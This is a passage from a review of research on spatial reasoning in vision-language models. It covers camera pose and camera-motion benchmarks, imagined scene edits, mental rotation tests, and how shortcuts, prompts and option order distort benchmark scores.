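| Other 14 VLMs | 0.35–0.51 | 0.35–0.51 |
| People (40 pairs from both) | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Deng and colleagues scored the classical methods only on the direction of movement, so LoFTR's 0.99 does not mean it recovered the pose precisely. GPT-5 did about as well as SIFT on ScanNet, and better at the widest angle (0.66 against 0.57). The other VLMs, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B, did no better than guessing. Some of the lowest scores are close to 0.33, and the researchers confirm that several models mostly repeated one answer.

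Deng and colleagues also swapped the two images in 300 pairs, which reverses the correct answer. GPT-5 reversed its own answer in 59.7% of cases, and most other models did so in about half or fewer. Deng and colleagues treat the failure to reverse as a separate failure of logical consistency. However, a model that is right 65% of the time, and whose errors on the two orderings are independent, would reverse its answer in 0.65² + 0.35² ≈ 55% of cases. GPT-5's result is therefore roughly what we would expect from its accuracy.

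### One movement at a time

A second test, VRRPI-Diag, uses pairs in which the camera made only one kind of movement. For example, it turned by more than 15 degrees to one side while its position and the other angles hardly changed. The prompt states which kind of movement occurred, and the model only has to choose its direction. These are the macro F1 scores of three of the 15 VLMs:

| Movement | Pairs | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-4o |
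|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn up or down (pitch) | 285 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Turn left or right (yaw) | 123 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Turn around the line of sight (roll) | 258 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Move left or right | 143 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Move up or down | 29 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Move forward or backward | 53 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B could usually tell left from right when the camera only turned or only moved sideways. When the camera did both, GPT-5 scored about 0.65 and Qwen3-VL-32B about 0.5. In the single-movement test, a model can find any object that shifted in the picture and choose the opposite direction. This shortcut fails when the foreground and background shift in opposite directions, as they can when the camera turns and moves sideways at once. One would expect this drop if the models follow shifts in the picture without using depth to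 separate the effects of the two movements.

Deng and colleagues conclude that VLMs do poorly on both movement along the camera's line of sight and rotation around it (roll), but their figures clearly support only the claim about roll. No model scored above 0.57 on roll. GPT-4o and several smaller models also did poorly on forward and backward movement, but GPT-5 did better on it than on sideways movement.

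Roll should be easy to detect, because the whole picture rotates around its centre and depth makes no difference. But the picture turns in the opposite direction to the camera, so a model can detect the rotation and still report the wrong direction. A model that always reversed the direction would score close to 0, whereas most scores are close to 0.5. The researchers report no human scores for VRRPI-Diag, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed.

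### Giving the model part of the answer

To find out where the reasoning breaks down, Deng and colleagues tested some of the intermediate steps separately.

The first questions were about positions within one image. GPT-5 scored 98.1% on an existing benchmark of such questions, but 84.8% and 87.0% on two sets of questions about the indoor images used in these tests. Some errors may therefore come from misreading a cluttered room.

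The next questions were about how an object's position changed from one image to the other, such as whether it had moved left or come closer. Guessing would score about 0.28. GPT-5 scored 0.58, and naming the object did not help (0.56). Naming it raised the scores of two reasoning models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 0.39 to 0.47 and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking from 0.34 to 0.46, which suggests that part of their difficulty was finding the same object in both images. The remaining models stayed near chance.

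GPT-5's score of 0.58 on the questions about object shifts is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect scores on pitch and yaw. If it worked out the camera's movement from how an object shifted, it should have been able to report that shift. It may use another cue, such as which parts of the room enter or leave the picture, or the questions about shifts may be harder for reasons unrelated to geometry.

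The last experiment returned to the direction of the camera's movement and provided increasing amounts of help:

1. The model received only the two images and the question.
2. The prompt also named an object visible in both.
3. The prompt also stated correctly how that object had shifted in the picture.
4. The prompt also explained that objects shift in the opposite direction to the camera.

Naming an object in the prompt made little difference. Stating which way the object shifted lowered performance, and most models failed to infer that the camera had moved the opposite way. The strongest models improved only when the prompt included the rule that these directions are opposite, and GPT-5 became almost perfect. Smaller models remained erratic.

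In the third condition, the model already has a verbal description of the shift, so poor vision or failed matching cannot fully explain its errors. It also has to know what the shift implies about the camera's motion, and most models did not apply that knowledge unprompted. The fall in scores suggests that some models may have mistaken the object's direction for the camera's. Similarly, in the LEGO test by Góral and colleagues, telling models which way the figure faced barely helped.

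The fourth condition is weaker evidence because it lets a model answer from the text alone. GPT-5's success there shows that it can follow the rule, but not that it can measure shifts in images. The results suggest at least two problems: many models are poor at comparing objects across images, and many fail to draw the right conclusion even when given the comparison. Deng and colleagues also suggest that image patches may be too coarse for precise comparison, but none of these experiments tests that.

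### Questions written by hand

VRRPI-Bench repeats one question about one kind of movement, so its scores might reflect an unusually awkward format. For *MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), six researchers in 3D vision wrote 1,000 four-option questions without templates. The questions are about real images, including indoor scans and driving footage, and none can be answered from one image alone.

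On the questions about how the camera moved, GPT-4.5 scored highest of the models at 41.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.4%, GPT-5 32.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23.0%, while people scored 98.6%. The percentages fit a set of 74 questions, which gives each model's score a margin of error of about ten percentage points. GPT-5's result is therefore compatible with guessing (25%), and the order of the models means little. The gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance.

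The researchers also gave the models the matches that classical software relies on, by placing the images side by side and drawing lines between corresponding points. Across the whole benchmark, this slightly helped two of the four models tested and hurt the other two. The models may have had trouble reading the lines, but the result agrees with the VRRPI-Diag finding that help with matching is not enough.

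### Naming a movement in a film

Tests based on video usually ask for the name of a camera movement. Film-makers use a standard vocabulary, and several of the terms describe movements that look alike:

| Name | What the camera does | What happens in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pan | Turns left or right | Near and distant things shift by similar amounts |
| Truck | Moves left or right | Near things shift more |
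| Dolly | Moves forward or backward | Near things change size more quickly |
| Zoom | Changes focal length without moving | Everything changes size in the same proportion |
| Arc | Circles a subject | Foreground and background shift in opposite directions |
| Tracking shot | Follows a moving subject | The subject stays in place and the background shifts |

Naming a movement takes less precision than estimating a pose. A 10-degree pan and a 40-degree pan have the same name, and *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) labels a camera static if no movement exceeds a set threshold. But names also depend on things that a pose leaves out, such as whether the camera is following someone. If a drone's camera points straight down while the drone descends, the camera moves forward along its line of sight, but most people would say that it moves down.

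Lin, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Camera Motions in Any Video*, worked with cinematographers to label the camera motion in about 3,000 internet videos for a benchmark called CameraBench. People also need practice to label camera motion well. In a study with about 100 participants, those with film experience were more than 15 percentage points more accurate than those without, and training raised both groups' accuracy by another 10 to 15 points.

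In one test, models had to detect 15 basic camera movements. They were scored on average precision, which measures how well a model ranks videos that contain a movement above those that don't. Guessing would average 12.2%. GPT-4o scored 36.4%, while MegaSAM, a recent program that estimates the camera's path, scored 50.1%. COLMAP, an older program of the same kind, scored 27.3%. It often fails when people or objects move through the scene, or when the camera only turns, which produces no parallax.

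Fine-tuning on about 1,400 other videos raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on this test from 29.5% to 59.3%, and its accuracy on a separate set of yes-or-no questions from 57.6% to 78.5%. But on the questions about easily confused movements, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 59.2%. The training evidently taught the model much of the vocabulary but did little to help it tell similar movements apart.

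Newer models had similar trouble with ACaM, a benchmark from *Natural Language Camera Movement Understanding* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It asks multiple-choice questions about videos that each have one main camera movement. On real videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.4% and people 93.4%. Gemini recognised 95% of tracking shots, but only 63% of rotations and 64% of translations. A model may be able to identify a tracking shot from a subject that stays in place in the frame while the background moves, without estimating the camera's path.

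Tan and colleagues describe models that mistook a truck (the camera moving sideways) for a pan (the camera turning sideways), confused left with right, or mistook the movement of racing cars for that of the camera. On 48 generated videos in which the camera moved forward slightly, Gemini 3 Pro detected the movement only 29% of the time when choosing between two options, and giving it four times as many frames did not help.

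Combinations of movements are harder still. In *CamChoreo* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.1 for finding the parts of a video in which a movement occurs, but 23.7 when it also had to identify every movement in each part. For video from moving cars, *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026) reports that simple classical methods outperformed VLMs, which tended to give the same answer most of the time.

The most recent results are much better for one model. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort on 1,000 yes-or-no questions from CameraBench and on the camera questions of two film benchmarks:

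| | CameraBench sample | CineTechBench | ShotBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.5% | 83.2% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.7% | 62.0% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.5% | 54.9% | 49.0% |
| People | 76.2% | 77.6% | 87.3% |

GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people on two of the three and is good at naming camera movements. The 48 participants ranged from professional film-makers to computer vision students, so some of their errors may come from not knowing the terms. Cheng and colleagues added components for camera pose and image motion to a 9-billion-parameter model, and it then scored 88.2% on the CameraBench sample.

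These scores don't show whether GPT-6 Astra could recover a pose from two photographs. A video shows the movement gradually over many frames, while the views in VRRPI-Bench can be 60 degrees apart with no frames in between. The VRRPI-Bench results include no model newer than GPT-5.

Gu and colleagues asked a VLM, Claude Sonnet 5, for a numerical pose. They gave it two images, the cameras' focal lengths and a tool for running code, and told it to match points and solve for the essential matrix. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit only for errors below 20 degrees, it scored 0.26 on indoor scenes, compared with 0.82 for the best dedicated estimator. The task mainly tested whether the model could write and run a classical program, and the researchers told it to report no movement if the program failed.

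## What tests of imagined changes to a scene show

### Recovering the scene, changing it and reading off the answer

A model can fail at any of the three steps in a question about an imagined change: recovering the scene, applying the change or reading off the answer. SpaceCast-Bench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, helps to separate them because some of its questions involve no change at all. These are its three levels, with the average scores of the best model:

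| Level | Questions | Task types | What the model has to imagine | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1,368 | 6 | No change | 67.1% |
| Local | 1,709 | 7 | One object moves in a straight line, circles another object or disappears | 45.3% |
| Global | 785 | 3 | The whole room turns by 90, 180 or 270 degrees around a fixed camera | 69.4% |

The 3,862 questions are about 182 real rooms with 3D scans. Software applies each change to the scan and calculates the correct answer, and at least two people checked every question. In 3,328 questions, no single picture shows all the objects involved. The first picture shows some of them, the last shows the others, and up to six pictures in between connect the two.

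Li and colleagues tested 21 models. Averaged over the 16 task types, guessing scores 25.9% and twelve volunteers scored 87.2%. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.7% and Qwen3.7-Plus 55.3%. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 39.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 38.3% and GPT-5.4 37.7%. Models specialised in spatial tasks scored near chance. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Opus or Fable model.

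The described change alters the correct answer in 2,217 of the 2,494 local and global questions. A model that answered every question correctly for the unchanged room would therefore get only about 11% of them right.

### Why turning a room can be easier than moving a lamp

The global questions require less information than the questions about moving one object, even though turning the whole room moves every object in it. The global questions are all about direction, and every turn is a multiple of 90 degrees. In the earlier example, a lamp at (1, 2) is to the right of a table at (0, 2). If the room turns 90 degrees clockwise around the camera, the lamp ends up on the camera's side of the table. The same would be true of a lamp at (3, 2), because the direction from table to lamp turns by 90 degrees however far apart they are. A model can work out the original direction and then count quarter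 turns, as GPT-5 probably did on MindCube's rotation questions.

Moving a single object makes distances matter. If the lamp moves 2 units to the left, it ends up to the left of the table if it started at (1, 2), but stays to the right if it started at (3, 2). Some local questions are also about how far apart two objects are or whether one hides the other, which depends on their size and shape. Li and colleagues suggest that a holistic grasp of the layout is enough for the global questions, but counting quarter turns, which requires much less, would also be enough.

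That explanation is probably incomplete, judging by how Qwen3.7-Plus did on the direction questions:

| Frame of reference | No change | One object moves in a straight line | The room turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera's | 50.8% | 49.8% | 61.2% |
| An object's, with a stated facing direction | 44.2% | 34.4% | 86.7% |
| Compass directions | 68.1% | 55.3% | 51.9% |

The model's high global average (66.6%) comes mainly from one task, in which it takes the position of an object in the turned room. It scored 86.7% on that task but only 44.2% on similar questions about the unaltered room. Having to imagine the room turned should not make a question easier, so the correct answers to this task may follow some pattern that helps certain models. The same pattern may hurt others, such as Qwen3-VL-4B, which scored 6.3% on the task, far below chance.

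Li and colleagues also describe individual failures. In a static question, models judged direction by the left-right positions of objects in the picture instead of their positions on the floor. When a question removed a tap from in front of a soap bottle, models concluded that the bottle was now fully visible, without checking whether anything else still hid part of it. When a table moved with a computer mouse on it, models treated the mouse as staying where it was or gave the direction of the table's movement as the answer. When the room turned, they just swapped left and right or answered from the original picture.

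The mouse example is surprising because the better models can usually identify which objects move together. Asked which objects would move along with another, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 80.4%, where guessing would give about 12%. So a model may correctly identify that the mouse moves with the table and still not use this when working out a direction. These examples are illustrations, so they don't show how common each error is. But commercial models gained about 31 points when the prompt included the layout as text, which suggests that many errors begin with getting the scene's layout wrong.

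### What the wrong answers have in common

A wrong answer to a four-option question gives little information about the model's mistake. *MindEdit-Bench* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore offers 8 to 24 options per question. Many options combine a direction with a distance, so a model's choice shows whether it got the direction, the distance or both wrong, and by how much.

The researchers photographed 120 private indoor scenes with smartphones, so models were less likely to have seen the pictures in training. They tested 15 VLMs on 1,003 questions, each based on three photos. Two of the six tasks involve imagined changes. In spatial editing, an object moves in a straight line or around a second object, and the model must give its new direction and distance from a reference object. In visibility editing, the model must choose the change that would make an object appear in another photo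 or disappear from it.

| Task | Chance | Average of 15 models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pair of objects | about 9% | 30.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.0% | 97.0% |
| Camera motion | about 7% | 20.0% | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, 40.2% | 91.1% |
| Another viewpoint, from one photo | about 4% | 11.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31.3% | 88.0% |
| Another viewpoint, from several photos | about 6% | 8.3% | Qwen3.6-Plus, 20.0% | 85.7% |
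| Spatial editing | 6.7% | 20.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36.9% | 80.8% |
| Visibility editing | about 10% | 19.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40.2% | 87.0% |

The human scores come from majority votes of three annotators, which are usually more accurate than one person's answers. Models did no worse on imagined changes than on imagined viewpoints, but the two tasks have different numbers of answer options, and the researchers warn against ranking the tasks by difficulty.

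Under the main prompt, models had to answer with only a letter. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 17.3% to 30.1%, and its score on visibility editing from 17.2% to 40.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score rose only from 34.6% to 35.8%. The scores in the table may therefore be lower than some models can achieve, but even the best score with reasoning is far below the human score of 87.9%.

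When models chose the wrong direction in spatial editing, they picked a 45-degree sector next to the correct one 1.7 times as often as random guessing would, and the opposite direction only 0.6 times as often. This suggests that they could roughly predict where the object would end up.

Models were particularly weak on depth. They answered 7.4% of the questions correctly when the correct direction was straight towards or away from the camera, compared with 18.0% when it was directly left or right. Yu and colleagues found a similar gap for camera motion, with 29.4% accuracy for movement forward or backward and 39.0% for movement to the side. These gaps would be expected if models rely on positions in the picture, which show left and right much more directly than depth. But in spatial editing, models were most accurate on diagonal directions (24.3%), which also require depth. Models may have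 chosen diagonal answers more often, which would raise their accuracy on those questions and lower it on the rest.

Moving an object around another one was harder than moving it in a straight line. In spatial editing, average accuracy was 13.5% for circular moves and 21.8% for straight ones. In visibility editing, it was 8.2% and 16.5%. This is consistent with the high scores for turning a whole room in SpaceCast-Bench, where all objects turn together and their distances do not affect the answer. In the editing tasks, one object circles a second while the reference object stays still, so the answer depends on where all three are.

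Some small models answered most visibility-editing questions with "None of the above." That answer was correct for 14.2% of these questions, but InternVL3-8B chose it 88.3% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 73.0%. They scored 12.4% and 10.1%, below the 14.2% they would have scored by always choosing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 14.5% of the time.

### Rotating abstract objects

Tests with abstract shapes don't require a model to recognise objects in a cluttered room. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPACE, a benchmark of 15 tasks taken from research on human and animal cognition. In one task, the model has to find the rotated version of an object like Shepard and Metzler's among four pictures. GPT-4o scored 33.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.9%, compared with 78.5% for people and 25% for guessing.

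Most SPACE tasks also have a text version. For mental rotation, the text version uses a small grid of numbers that must be rotated in two dimensions. GPT-4o scored 41.9% on it, and people scored 90.0%. This version is easier than the picture version because nothing rotates in depth, and it needs no vision, so GPT-4o's low score shows that poor visual perception was not its only problem. On perspective taking, where the two versions are more alike, GPT-4o scored 26.5% with pictures and 55.5% with text.

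Since then, models have become much better at rotation within the picture plane, but have improved less at rotation in depth. When Cai and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the SpatialViz benchmark, it scored 91.3% on flat rotation but 30.0% on 3D rotation. Shepard and Metzler's participants took no longer to respond to rotations in depth than to flat ones. GPT-5 may do worse on 3D rotation because turning a figure in depth hides some faces and exposes others, whereas a flat rotation leaves every part visible, so a model can compare the parts one by one.

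The 3D task shows a stack of cubes and three alternatives, and the model must pick the one that is not a rotation of the original. The best score in the original SpatialViz study was 36.3%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while people scored about 79%. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) reports 50.0% for GPT-5.2 without tools or special prompting. The published percentages fit a set of 80 questions, which would give that score a margin of error of about 11 points. GPT-5.2 is probably better than guessing (33%) but well below people.

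Some benchmarks of this kind may let models answer without rotating anything. In *PURESPACE*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, each question shows an object made of stacked layers with right-angled outlines, and four pictures to choose from. The tasks are to find the object after a 45-degree turn (rotation), its view from above (projection), or the piece that would complete it into a cube (completion). The wrong options come from unrelated objects in the easy version, and from copies of the original object with one corner moved in the hard version.

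| Task | GPT-5, easy / hard | GPT-4o, easy / hard | People, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 40.3% / 31.0% | 37.4% / 33.9% | 96.9% / 90.6% |
| Projection | 39.3% / 43.6% | 35.7% / 57.3% | 100% / 99.4% |
| Completion | 36.4% / 29.0% | 35.8% / 42.3% | 94.4% / 92.5% |

Each model score is based on 1,200 questions, while 16 people answered a sample of 60. People did slightly worse on the hard questions than on easier ones, but GPT-4o did much better on the hard questions in two of the three tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues take the absence of a clear link between difficulty and accuracy as a sign that models lack real spatial understanding.

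The design of the hard options suggests a more specific explanation. Each wrong option differs from the correct one by a single corner, but two wrong options usually differ from each other by two corners. The correct picture is therefore the most similar to the others, and a model could find it without looking at the original object. The researchers did not test this, but they could have done so by showing models only the four options.

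A model can also describe the change correctly and still choose the wrong picture. *Mind's Eye* (2026) reports that this happened in 61.1% of cases with a model it calls Qwen-7B, although the model also often got the angles around individual axes wrong.

### Whether errors rise with the angle

People's response times suggest that they mentally rotate objects step by step. If VLMs did the same, and each step could introduce an error, their accuracy should fall steadily as the angle of rotation increases. The evidence that it does is mixed.

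The clearest support comes from Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*. They showed people and models pairs of letter-like shapes, rotated within the picture plane in steps of 10 degrees, and asked whether the second was the same as the first or a mirror image. Models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation made more errors as the angle grew, especially beyond 75 degrees, while people's accuracy fell much less. For angles up to 90 degrees, the models tended to be less accurate where people were slower (a correlation of −0.88).

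Vision encoders tested without a language model show a similar decline. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, trained small classifiers on the encoders' features to distinguish rotated block figures from mirror images. Accuracy fell as the allowed difference in tilt between the two views increased. The paper compares this with human response times, but the resemblance is loose because people can take more time over a larger angle, while an encoder does the same amount of computation for every angle.

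Other studies found no steady decline. In the tests of viewpoint change described earlier, quarter turns were harder than half turns. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dip for GPT-4o and o4-mini, which did worst when a figure's viewpoint differed from their own by 45 to 135 degrees. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions about what the figure could see rose from 40% when the two viewpoints were nearly aligned to 75% when they were nearly opposite. Another model's accuracy stayed between 75% and 79% at every angle, which is the pattern closest to how people judge what someone else can see.

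These differences may arise because the tasks allow different shortcuts. A model can often answer a viewpoint question about a half turn just by swapping left and right, but swapping does not help it tell a rotated letter from its mirror image.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) asked models how far an object had turned. Its benchmark, OR-Bench, uses photographs of 73 products on a turntable. Most of the 12 VLMs tested could tell whether a product had turned between two photos, and the best were almost always right. But when asked whether the turn was small, medium or large, the models averaged only 40.5%, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing and 88.9% for people.

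Models did even worse when they had to choose the exact angle from nine possibilities between 0 and 180 degrees. Three open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees in 92% to nearly 100% of their answers, and they did the same when the researchers removed the pictures. They recognised 0 degrees reliably but were right at most 2.5% of the time when the angle was not 0, 90 or 180 degrees. Rounding to the nearest of these angles would not explain the errors, because the models often answered 90 degrees for turns much closer to 0 or 180. People also found the task hard and got 56.5% correct, but their errors were typically small, such as mistaking 30 degrees for 45.

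OR-Bench also tests whether a model can apply a rotation instead of measuring one. The model sees a product, reads how far and in which direction it turns, and picks the photo that shows the result. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 12 models at 37.5%, and the others scored between 24.0% and 36.5%. People scored 87.2%. The question states the angle, so these errors cannot come from failing to estimate it.

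## Whether the scores measure spatial reasoning

The gaps described in the last three sections matter only if the scores reflect how well models reason about space. A model can find the right answer from the way a question is written, and it can lose marks for an unfinished response or a reasonable reading of an ambiguous phrase.

### Answering without the images

One check is to ask the same questions without the images. BedBench reports this check for three open models. Its block objects are the ones Qwen3.5-27B learned to count by colour in the experiment described earlier. The table gives accuracy with the images, then without them. The last column shows what a model would score by always giving the answer that is most often correct.

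| Task | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash | One fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the silhouette that does not fit a block object | 55.7 / 37.3% | 47.3 / 37.3% | 45.4 / 33.7% | 37.3% |
| The same for a scene of several shapes | 36.2 / 38.1% | 42.3 / 40.7% | 37.3 / 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Say whether any column of blocks exceeds a given height | 89.6 / 77.0% | 83.0 / 23.0% | 78.0 / 23.0% | 77.0% |
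| Count the blocks, written answer | 39.8 / 0% | 35.0 / 0% | 22.2 / 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Count the blocks, correct option always third | 91.8 / 56.0% | 78.0 / 100% | 80.0 / 86.8% | 100% |

The images helped all three models with the silhouettes of single objects. They made almost no difference for scenes with several shapes, so the scores on that task are not evidence of spatial ability.

A large drop in score without the images can also be misleading. On the question about column height, each model without images gave the same answer every time. Qwen3.5-27B happened to choose the more common answer and scored 77%, while the other two chose the rarer one and fell to 23%. The size of the drop therefore depended on which answer the model defaulted to, as well as on how much it had used the images.

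BedBench's two counting tasks use the same objects, but one requires a written answer and the other is multiple choice. In the multiple-choice version, the researchers deliberately listed five numbers in increasing order, with the correct one always in the middle. Gemma 4 31B chose the third option every time without images and scored 100%, compared with 78% when it had the images. Across twelve open models, accuracy was on average 39 percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version than on the written one. BedBench's regular multiple-choice tasks shuffle the options, which removes this shortcut.

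### Patterns in the questions

Removing the images shows what a model can already guess, but not what it could learn to guess from similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a model could learn this way on VSI-Bench, a widely used benchmark with 5,130 questions about 288 indoor videos. They split the questions into five groups, trained the text-only model Qwen2-7B on four of them, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been tested. Without receiving any video, the model improved its average score from 24.7 before training to 42.7 after.

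Some of the patterns are simple. The answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2, and dishwashers are nearly the same size in every home. In CV-Bench, another benchmark built from templates, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that include them, and bookcases are the closer object in none of their 42.

Qwen2-7B learned from the benchmark's own answers, which a model under test should not have seen. Its score therefore shows how much a model could exploit patterns in those answers, not how much GPT-5 or Gemini did. But the same patterns appear in training data made with the same templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 such questions about other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the apparent gain in spatial ability may have come from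 learning which answers are likely.

The researchers then released VSI-Bench-Debiased, which leaves out 54% of the questions, mainly because their answers were predictable. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with video. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged. The new version is better but still has shortcuts, and the researchers did not repeat the text-only training on it. It also has a different mix of questions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

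### Solving a maze as text

A model can also use the image but solve the problem in an unexpected way. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of 100 mazes of up to 13 × 13 cells. The models had to give a shortest path move by move, or say that no path existed. GPT-5.5 solved 96 mazes at medium reasoning effort, but only 15 with reasoning turned off.

Claude's written reasoning shows that it copied the maze into text row by row, then tried paths and backed up whenever it reached a wall. It often made mistakes in the copying. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 read one 8 × 8 maze as 10 × 10. When Rodríguez Salgado supplied a correct text grid instead of the picture, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 31 to 90 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 2 to 80, all at low effort.

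GPT's reasoning is hidden, so the claim that it works the same way is an inference from its use of reasoning tokens. A test with a prompt that forbade text grids and step-by-step search did not show whether this is true. GPT-5.4 still solved 17 of 20 mazes, compared with 19 under the normal prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept writing out the rows despite the instruction.

Rodríguez Salgado concludes that high scores on such tasks do not show human-like spatial understanding. That is fair, but copying the maze into a text grid and searching it is still a form of spatial reasoning. The grid records which cells are next to each other, so searching it is a sound way to find a path. The method would also work on a new maze, unlike always choosing the third option.

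The more important limit is that a maze drawn from above is already a map. With a photograph of a room, a model has to work out depth before it can make a similar map. GPT-5.5's score therefore shows that it can read a flat layout and plan a route through it, but not that it can recover a layout from a few photographs.

The study's hardest test may also understate what GPT-5.5 can do. On ten 20 × 20 mazes, it correctly identified the three with no path but solved only one of the other seven. Rodríguez Salgado attributes this mainly to the limit on output length, but only two responses reached it. In three others, GPT-5.5 gave a path of the right length that was not on the list of accepted paths. That list holds at most 50 shortest paths per maze, but even an empty 5 × 5 grid has 70 between opposite corners. Some of the three paths may therefore have been correct.

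### What "left of the chair" means

Some low scores may come from the wording of the question. "Left of the chair" can mean the left side as seen from the camera, or the side where someone sitting in the chair would have their left hand. Suppose the camera is at (0, 0) and faces north, with a chair at (0, 2) and a lamp at (1, 2). From the camera, the lamp is to the right of the chair whichever way the chair is turned. By the chair's own sides, the answer changes:

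| The chair faces | The lamp, from the camera | The lamp, by the chair's own sides |
|---|---|---|
| North, away from the camera | Right | Right |
| East | Right | In front |
| South, towards the camera | Right | Left |
| West | Right | Behind |

If a benchmark's answers use one meaning and a model's answers use the other, they match in only one of these four cases. A model that made no geometric errors would then score 25%, the same as guessing among four options.

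Most of the tests described earlier avoid this by specifying where the observer stands and which way they face. But people don't always follow a stated frame, as SpinBench's questions about a turning face showed. When the wording confuses people this much, a model's errors on the same question are weak evidence of poor spatial reasoning.

Two checks help to tell whether a model misread the question or failed at the geometry. One is to give people the same wording, as SCOPE did. The other is to look for scores well below chance, which suggest that a model consistently misread the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have done this when asked which way a face had turned from the person's own perspective. Most models scored close to chance on combined camera movements, so a consistent misreading cannot explain those scores.

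### Prompts, unfinished answers and the order of options

Cai and colleagues developed a common protocol, EASI, to make results comparable across their eight benchmarks. They use a single prompt instructing the model to reason step by step and put its final answer between tags. If the tags are missing, software searches for phrases such as "Final answer", and if that fails too, the response counts as wrong. They also ran each benchmark with its original prompt. Five of the original prompts call for an answer without written reasoning.

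Changing the prompt moved GPT-5's score by at most 2.2 points on any benchmark, but it sometimes moved smaller models' scores much more. A model listed as Qwen3-8B-Instruct scored 57.9 on VSI-Bench with the original prompt and 39.7 with the common one. GPT-5 scored 55.0 and 52.8, so which model scored higher depended on the prompt.

Research groups can get different scores on the same benchmark even when the prompt makes little difference. The MindCube scores reported earlier average about 47% for GPT-5 and 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when weighted to match the benchmark's 1,050-question subset. On that subset, Cai and colleagues measured 57% and 60% with their own prompt, and almost the same scores with MindCube's prompt. Differences in model version, reasoning effort or answer extraction might explain the gap. A difference of a few points between two models tested by different groups is therefore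 very weak evidence that one is better, although all these scores are far below people's.

Unfinished responses can push a score below chance. Grok 4 scored 20.0% on SpatialViz, where guessing would give 25.1%, because some of its responses hit the length limit before it gave an answer. If it did no worse than chance on the questions it answered, it left at least a fifth of the test unanswered, so its score is little evidence of how well it can rotate or fold shapes.

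Scores also depend on how answers are graded. On CV-Bench, the untrained Qwen2-7B often began its response with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave such responses the credit expected from guessing, and found that training on the benchmark's text raised the score by 13.1 points. If they had counted those responses as wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points, partly because the model had learned the answer format.

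Models may also favour certain option positions. Cai and colleagues tested for this on MMSI-Bench by asking each four-option question four times with the options rotated. GPT-5 answered 41.9% of questions correctly in the ordinary test, but only 26.1% correctly in every rotation. Guessing, rather than position bias, explains most of this drop. A model that knew the answers to 22.5% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 41.9% on the ordinary test and 23% on the stricter one. The same calculation predicts stricter-test scores of 11% for GPT-5-mini and 9% for GPT-5-nano, which scored 13.8% and 9.8%. For these models, correcting the ordinary score for chance gives nearly the same result as asking every question four times.

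### The same answer from every view

The distance between two objects stays the same wherever the camera stands, so a model that understands the scene should give the same distance from every view. A model that always outputs "2 metres" will also be consistent. Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, tested for this with 176 pairs of regions in 80 indoor and outdoor scenes. Each pair appears in two to ten views, which gives 1,308 questions.

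The table shows how often each model gave its most common answer across all pairs. It also shows the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each answer. A model that gave four answers equally often would have an effective number of 4. ZoeDepth is a network built to estimate depth, and the other three are VLMs.

| Model | Average error | Most common answer | Effective number of answers |
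|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.59 m | 1.0% | 450 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.22 m | 19.4% | 12 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.42 m | 40.1% | 7 |
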